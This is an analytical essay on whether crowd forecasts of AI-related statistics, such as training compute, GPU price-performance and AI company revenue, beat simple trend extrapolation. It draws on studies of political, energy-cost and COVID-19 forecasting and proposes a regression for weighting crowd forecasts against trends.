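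The performance of the fastest computer is much harder to extrapolate than the total, because it rises in large steps. In November 2020 the leader was Japan's Fugaku, at 0.442 exaflops. Extending the growth of the previous two years gives about 1.36 exaflops for November 2022. Extending the growth of the previous year alone gives 3.9, because Fugaku was three times as fast as the leader a year earlier. The community median on Metaculus' *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021) was 1.34, and the result was 1.1. The crowd's forecast was therefore almost identical to the two-year trend and far closer to the result than the one-year trend.

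None of this evidence is closely related to AI. Prieto notes that the computers on the TOP500 list mostly run numerical simulations and that some of the fastest have no GPUs, the chips that AI developers rely on.

### When GPU prices jumped

The tournament's worst misses were on the performance per dollar of the best GPUs, measured as a graphics benchmark score divided by price. For June 2021, the community's median forecast was 63.9 and the outcome was 40.8, according to Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)*. For January 2022, the median was 68.1 and the outcome was below 40, the lowest value on the scale.

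Trend extrapolation would have failed too. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* finds that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Starting from 60 in February 2021 (an assumed figure, though close to what the crowd expected), this trend gives about 66 for June 2021 and 77 for January 2022. The crowd would have been more accurate than this trend both times, but less accurate than a forecast of no change.

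Pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed GPU prices up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that compute trends have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware, but those economics include shortages, which can reverse a steady trend for a year or more. A later question in the same group resolved at 80.1, so performance per dollar eventually recovered.

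The community's Baseline scores on the two questions were −159 and −64, so a flat distribution would have done much better. Forecasters had put almost no probability on a fall of this size. A trend extrapolation with error margins based on less volatile years would also have been overconfident.

### The largest training run

Other tournament questions asked how much computing the largest AI training run would use by certain dates. The unit was the petaFLOPS-day, which is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. When the questions opened in January 2021, the largest known training run was GPT-3's, at about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days.

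The best-known trend at the time came from OpenAI. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or grown almost elevenfold a year. The table extends that trend from GPT-3's value in January 2021.

| Date | Crowd | 3.5-month doubling | Persistence | Outcome |
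|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 17,000 | 39,000 | 3,640 | 13,500 |
| February 2023 | 57,000 | 514,000 | 3,640 | 31,700 |

The crowd's forecast was 26% too high for the first date and 80% too high for the second, according to figures in Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*. Both rules did far worse. OpenAI's trend gave a value 16 times too high for 2023, and persistence gave one almost nine times too low.

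This is the crowd's best result on a growth series, although OpenAI's trend was easy to beat by 2021. The compute record had risen much more slowly since late 2017, but extrapolating from those years alone would have given far too low a forecast. Forecasters judged fairly well how much of the earlier growth would return. They had done worse two years earlier, on Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019). The community gave a 70% chance that a training run would reach about 6 × 10^23 operations by the end of 2019, but none did. Someone who trusted the 3.5-month doubling trend would probably have given an even higher chance.

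The record for training compute grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year from GPT-3 to the February 2023 outcome. The clearest recent measurements are of spending rather than the size of individual training runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

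A spending trend is a poor baseline for the size of the largest training run, because companies also buy compute for experiments and for serving customers. Anthropic's own figures suggest that the gap between total spending and the largest run can be large. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, or about 1.2 million petaFLOPS-days. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

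### Who decides how much compute a model used?

Kaplan's disclosure was unusual. Companies normally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most recent questions about training compute therefore depend on outsiders' estimates.

Even Kaplan's statement doesn't settle how much compute the largest training run has used. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the figure includes training done after a model's initial pretraining, and that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26. But one reply points out that a statement about most models leaves room for the largest ones, such as Mythos, to have used more.

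As with revisions to METR's time horizons, a constant overestimate has little effect on the comparison between crowd and baseline, but a correction partway through can make it misleading. Suppose estimates are four times too high and true compute grows fourfold in a year. If the developer then publishes the real figure, the series will show no growth, and a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, will beat one that correctly predicted the growth.

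In an open question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether any model will reach 10^27 operations before June 1, 2027. The answer will depend on developers' statements, or on Epoch AI's estimates if there are none. Forecasters therefore have to predict both how much compute developers will use and how much they will disclose.

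Some forecasts can't be scored because the government process that would have settled them ends first. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked about an official finding that a model had used at least 10^26 operations. The community gave it a 90% chance, but Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that had set that threshold.

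The definition of training compute has also become less clear. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that pretraining made up 90–99% of the total when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use large amounts of compute to generate synthetic training data, train one model on another's outputs, and teach models to reason. Extrapolating from pretraining figures will give too low a forecast if the question includes this other compute, even if the pretraining trend continues.

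### AI company revenue in 2025

Revenue is easier to define than training compute, but the starting value was a problem in the AI Digest survey's revenue question. The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the latest value. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

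Epoch AI says many respondents seemed to be extrapolating growth of 2–3x per year. Tripling the value they saw gives $14.1 billion, which was slightly less accurate than the crowd's forecast.

However, the $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, a total of $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the outcome than the crowd's forecast was. Correcting the starting value improved the simple rule's forecast by $5.1 billion, while the crowd had improved on the uncorrected rule by only $1.9 billion.

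Forecasters could have made most of this correction without newer data. Revenue that triples every year grows 4.3-fold in the 16 months from August 2024 to December 2025, which would take it from $4.7 billion to about $20 billion. The crowd's forecast of $16 billion implies growth of only 2.5-fold a year, in the middle of the range that respondents mentioned.

The rule beats the crowd only if it assumes growth near the top of that range. Doubling the corrected value of $6.4 billion gives $12.8 billion, which is worse than the crowd's forecast, and the rule needs growth of more than 2.5-fold to do better. A proper baseline would use a growth rate calculated from earlier revenue figures instead of an assumed tripling.

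Revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the corrected value, so both forecasts were far too low. Respondents were also overconfident. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome, the lowest share on any of the survey's seven numeric questions.

Some respondents may have thought the question was about total revenue for 2025, which would be lower than the annualised figure in December. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year, while the rest were too vague to tell.

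### Public concern about AI

The same people made the opposite mistake on the survey's question about public concern, where their forecast was too high. They predicted 2% and the outcome was 0.625%, so they were off by a factor of 3.2. Persistence was much closer, since its forecast of about 0.4% was too low by a factor of about 1.6.

Respondents expected revenue to rise 3.4-fold and public concern to rise fivefold from the values they saw. Revenue rose 6.5-fold and concern rose about 1.6-fold. A general belief that AI would grow quickly helped respondents beat persistence on revenue, but it led them to expect far too large a rise in public concern.

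Repeating the last value was a sensible rule for this series. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.4% is four people, so much of the change from one poll to the next is noise. The forecasters don't seem to have worked from past values in much detail. Epoch AI suspects that many picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%. Some who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to cause a surge of public attention.

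## What follows if a crowd cannot beat extrapolation?

If a crowd forecasts fifty AI statistics no better than a trend line through the past values, several explanations fit the result. The most obvious is that the forecasters knew nothing useful beyond those values. Of the other explanations, some would justify dropping the crowd, while others would justify paying the forecasters more or giving them better data.

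### Why a crowd might do no better than the trend

A crowd may fail to beat extrapolation because its members are extrapolating too. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey seemed to forecast revenue by assuming that it would double or triple in a year. If most of a crowd does this, its median will be close to the trend on nearly every question and will have similar errors, so using the crowd's forecast instead of the trend adds little but does no harm.

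A crowd may also depart from the trend often and by a lot on questions where nobody could have known which way the outcome would go. For example, a benchmark record can depend on whether one strong model comes out just before or just after the deadline. If this is the explanation, hiring better forecasters wouldn't help much, and the crowd should do worse than the trend, because departures that contain no information only add error.

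Better forecasters would help if crowds fail to beat extrapolation because they lack effort, incentives or current data. In that case, people who looked up the latest record or had money at stake should be more accurate than others. The evidence from AI forecasts is mixed. Prize money didn't produce unusually good scores in the Metaculus tournament, but an outdated starting score could explain about half of the AI Digest crowd's error on Cybench.

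The comparison may also be flawed. If someone chose the extrapolation rule after seeing the outcomes, the crowd should do better against that rule on new questions. If there were too few questions, the estimated gap between crowd and trend will have a wide margin of error, which could hide a real advantage for the crowd.

### Regressing the actual departure on the forecast departure

One calculation can separate some of these explanations. As before, T is the trend forecast, C the crowd's forecast and Y the outcome, all in units that are comparable across questions. For each resolved question, take the crowd's departure from the trend, C − T, and the actual departure, Y − T. Then find the slope b that best fits

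Y − T = b(C − T) + error

By least squares, the slope is

b = Σ(C − T)(Y − T) / Σ(C − T)²

A slope near 1 means that the crowd's departures from the trend are informative and about the right size, while a slope near 0 means that they are noise. A slope in between means that they tend to point the right way but go too far, so a user should shrink the crowd's forecast toward the trend. The combined forecast is T + b(C − T), which gives the crowd a weight of b and the trend a weight of 1 − b.

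Here are five invented questions, with the departures in percentage points.

| Question | Crowd's departure | Actual departure | Trend's error | Crowd's error | Combined forecast's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −6 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | +8 | +3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | +10 | +6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean | | | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The products of the two departures sum to 110 and the crowd's squared departures sum to 220, so the slope is 0.5. The crowd and the trend have the same average error, but halving each of the crowd's departures gives a much better forecast than either.

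The crowd and the trend also tie on squared error in this example, and whenever that happens the slope is exactly 0.5. The sum of the crowd's squared errors is

Σ(Y − C)² = Σ(Y − T)² − 2Σ(C − T)(Y − T) + Σ(C − T)²

The first term on the right is the trend's own squared error. The crowd can tie with the trend only if the other terms cancel, which happens when the products add up to half of the crowd's squared departures. So if a crowd often disagrees with the trend and still ties with it over many questions, it has useful information but its departures are twice as large as they should be, and dropping it would be a mistake. A crowd whose departures are pure noise has a slope of 0 and does worse than the trend.

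The table slightly overstates the combined forecast's accuracy because its weight was fitted to the same five outcomes used to score it. Estimating the slope for each question from the other four raises the average error to 1.1. Real data are also much noisier. Suppose the unforeseen part of the actual departures from the trend is typically twice the size of the departures the crowd forecast. The standard error of the slope is then about 2/√n for n independent questions, so an 80% chance of distinguishing a slope of 0.5 from 0 requires about 125 questions.

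No set of AI questions discussed so far comes close to that. On Foretell's eight AI metrics, the slope is again 1.07, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.0. For the three supercomputer totals, measured in logs against the two-year trend, the slope is 0.24. A slope that low would give the trend about three-quarters of the weight, but three results from one series are far too few to rely on.

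With so little data, a plain average of the crowd and the trend is probably the safest combination. It has a lower squared error than the trend when the true slope is above 0.25, and a lower squared error than the crowd when the slope is below 0.75. After its test, CSET also suggested that combining projections with crowd forecasts might be more accurate than using projections alone.

If the crowd hardly ever departs from the trend, there is too little variation to estimate a slope, so the size of the crowd's departures is worth checking first. A low slope can't show whether actual departures from the trend were unforecastable or the forecasters were careless. Distinguishing the two requires comparing groups, such as people who saw the current data and people who didn't.

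A bad baseline can also distort the slope, because T is on both sides of the equation. On the AI Digest survey's revenue question, the crowd's forecast was above the tripling rule's forecast if the rule started from the outdated revenue figure, and below it if the rule started from the corrected one. Revenue ended up far higher than any of these forecasts, so the crowd departed from the rule in the right direction in the first case and in the wrong direction in the second.

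### Political experts and "more of the same"

The best-known comparison of experts with simple rules is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Some 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and other experts made about 28,000 predictions, and the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing but slightly less accurate than rules that always predicted more of the same (Gardner and Tetlock, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, 2011). Summaries often reduce these results to the claim that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

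The questions usually offered three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that the experts rated the likelihood of each outcome, while the "chimp" gave each a one-third chance. He repeats the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that hard questions with narrow answer choices make the chimp look better. Nobody could lose credibility by predicting growth of a million per cent, because that wasn't an option. The objection is weaker against the extrapolation rules, which were applied to the same questions and did better than the average expert.

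Formal statistical models beat both the experts and the simple rules. These autoregressive distributed lag models predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. If Tetlock fitted them only to data available at the time, then the experts missed some departures from the simple rules that could have been forecast.

Collins suggests that low effort may be part of the reason. The experts had little at stake in the survey, and many probably answered without much thought. But he also notes that they did no better in their own fields, where some of them might already have had suitable models.

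Tetlock found that forecasters' style of thinking mattered more than their credentials. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, did worse than chance, while "foxes", who drew on many sources and qualified their conclusions, beat chance and sometimes slightly beat extrapolation.

All of these results are for people forecasting alone. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. Since the typical expert was only slightly less accurate than extrapolation, the average of those experts' forecasts could well have matched or beaten it. The book is therefore good evidence against relying on a single expert, but much weaker evidence against relying on a crowd.

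### Energy costs, where both methods were too cautious

Energy technology is closer to AI hardware, since costs in both tend to fall by a percentage each year. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts from various earlier years against actual costs in 2019. For six technologies, they compared structured interviews and surveys of experts with four models that extrapolated costs either over time or as a function of how much of the technology had been installed.

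The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and their 90% ranges contained it much more often, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a climate research centre involved in the study. The researchers warn against generalising from this because they had few technologies, all from the same sector, and the forecasts covered at most ten years.

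For five of the six technologies, costs in 2019 were lower than the median forecasts from either method. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past data nor expert opinion reflected. Something similar happened in AI with Cybench, where the trend and the crowd forecast were both far too low.

Combining forecasts can't fix this, because any weighted average of two forecasts that are too low is also too low. A constant can be added to the regression to measure the shared error:

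Y − T = a + b(C − T) + error

Here *a* is the average amount by which outcomes exceed the trend after allowing for the crowd's departures from it. Adding *a* to the next forecast helps only if the error repeats, and it may not. Experts have also erred the other way on energy. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

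When a technology is too new to have any cost data, experts are often the only source, but asking them for a cost may not be the best use of their knowledge. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need. Researchers then match those ratings to the rates at which the costs of earlier technologies fell. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. For a new AI benchmark, the equivalent would be to ask people which older benchmarks it resembles and take the rate of progress from the data on those benchmarks.

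### COVID-19, where judgment helped at the turning points

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) tested human forecasts against models every week from October 2020 to March 2021, predicting cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Only 32 people took part, a typical crowd forecast combined predictions from six of them, and the two who forecast every week co-wrote the study.

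Bosse and colleagues scored everyone with the weighted interval score, which is closely related to the CRPS. They then divided each score by that of an ensemble, which combined the models submitted by other research groups. The table shows results for forecasts two weeks ahead, and a figure below 1 is better than the ensemble.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Ensemble of other groups' models | 1 | 1 |
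| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

The renewal model is the closest here to a trend baseline. It estimates how many people each infected person is currently infecting and assumes that number will stay the same, which roughly continues the latest exponential trend. The crowd's score was 36% lower than this model's on cases and 30% lower on deaths. Part of the crowd's advantage came from combining forecasts, while the renewal model was a single forecast.

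Much of the renewal model's poor performance came when the trend changed. In November 2020, German cases stopped rising and began to fall. None of the forecasts predicted this, but the crowd adjusted fastest. Its members may have known that Germany had announced a partial lockdown on November 2 and stricter testing criteria on November 11. The renewal model, which had done slightly better than the other forecasts while cases were climbing, kept projecting exponential growth.

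Deaths depend heavily on cases reported in earlier weeks, so a model with a good estimate of the delay has an advantage. The convolution model predicted deaths from those earlier cases and slightly outperformed the crowd two weeks ahead. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people are fairly good at sensing changes that are hard to model, but struggle to work out exactly how cases turn into deaths.

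In their results, the convolution model predicted deaths less accurately than the ensemble but was still useful, because adding it would have improved the ensemble's forecasts at every horizon. Adding the crowd improved the forecasts for cases but mostly made those for deaths worse.

A later test in Britain was less favourable to human forecasters. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a crowd did about as well as an official European ensemble between May and August 2021, though the result depended on details of the scoring. Some participants forecast only how many people each infected person would infect, and a model calculated cases and deaths from that. This method did about as well as direct forecasting for cases and less well for deaths.

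### When a crowd is worth the money

If a crowd is only as accurate as trend extrapolation on a routine series, such as quarterly job postings, extrapolation is the better choice because it costs almost nothing. The money saved would do more good on crowd forecasts for questions that have no past data to extrapolate.

The rule is less automatic than this argument implies. Changing the starting year alone changed the one-year forecast of METR's time horizon almost fivefold. Someone has to choose that year, and one analyst's judgment isn't obviously better than a hundred people's. A crowd could forecast the growth rate and leave the compounding to a formula, as in the British study, but the results there give no reason to expect a large gain.

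Crowds can also react to announcements, such as a delayed model or new limits on chip exports, before any effect appears in the data. The German case forecasts are the best evidence for this. But people can react too strongly, as AI Digest's respondents did after OpenAI announced o3. A sensible arrangement would be to publish the trend as the default forecast and consult a crowd when something has happened that past values don't yet reflect. Showing the crowd the trend might lead people to repeat it, although forecasters on Foretell saw the past values and still departed from the projection by about the right amount.

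A trend with an error formula gives a full probability distribution, so a crowd isn't needed for that, and the crowd's distribution may be worse. In the German and Polish case forecasts, the crowd's 90% intervals contained the outcome only 55% of the time at two weeks ahead and 38% at four, because people barely widened them for the longer horizon. The AI Digest respondents' intervals did much better on benchmark scores, but not on revenue. Bosse and colleagues suggest widening human intervals after people submit them. A user could also keep the crowd's median and base the interval's width on the size of past forecast errors.

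Accuracy may also be the wrong test for someone deciding whether to act. Bosse and colleagues point out that a forecaster may already have assumed a future intervention. Suppose a crowd predicts slow growth in training compute because it expects governments to restrict compute. An official would misread that forecast by concluding that restrictions are unnecessary. A trend projection is easier to interpret here because it describes what would happen if past growth continued.

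### From one year to ten

Most of the resolved AI forecasts looked two years ahead or less, so it is risky to assume that the same method will win over ten years. In the drift formula, new shocks cause most of the error at short horizons, but as the horizon grows, most of it comes from not knowing the true growth rate. Accuracy over one year therefore depends mostly on predicting the next few releases, while accuracy over ten depends mostly on predicting whether growth will continue at the same pace.

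Some trends that hold for a year can't last for ten. If AI company revenue tripled every year for a decade from its 2025 level of $30.4 billion, it would reach about $1,800 trillion, more than ten times the output of the world economy today. Growth has to slow before then, but past revenue is almost no help in predicting when. A crowd that loses to extrapolation every year could still beat it over the decade by expecting a slowdown.

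But there is little evidence that people can judge the timing well. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100, so the short-range results couldn't be used to decide which long-range views to trust. Questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a first check of forecasts made about eight years ahead.

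The few data on long-range forecasts come from politics. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change. Some forecasts were for 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no short-range advantage.

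So a short-range advantage was some guide to long-range accuracy, at least on these questions. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the study, including small samples and forecasters who had little time to think. To give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate, they also chose things that rarely change, with no more than a quarter of cases changing over 25 years. By contrast, AI revenue grew more than fourfold in 2025 alone.
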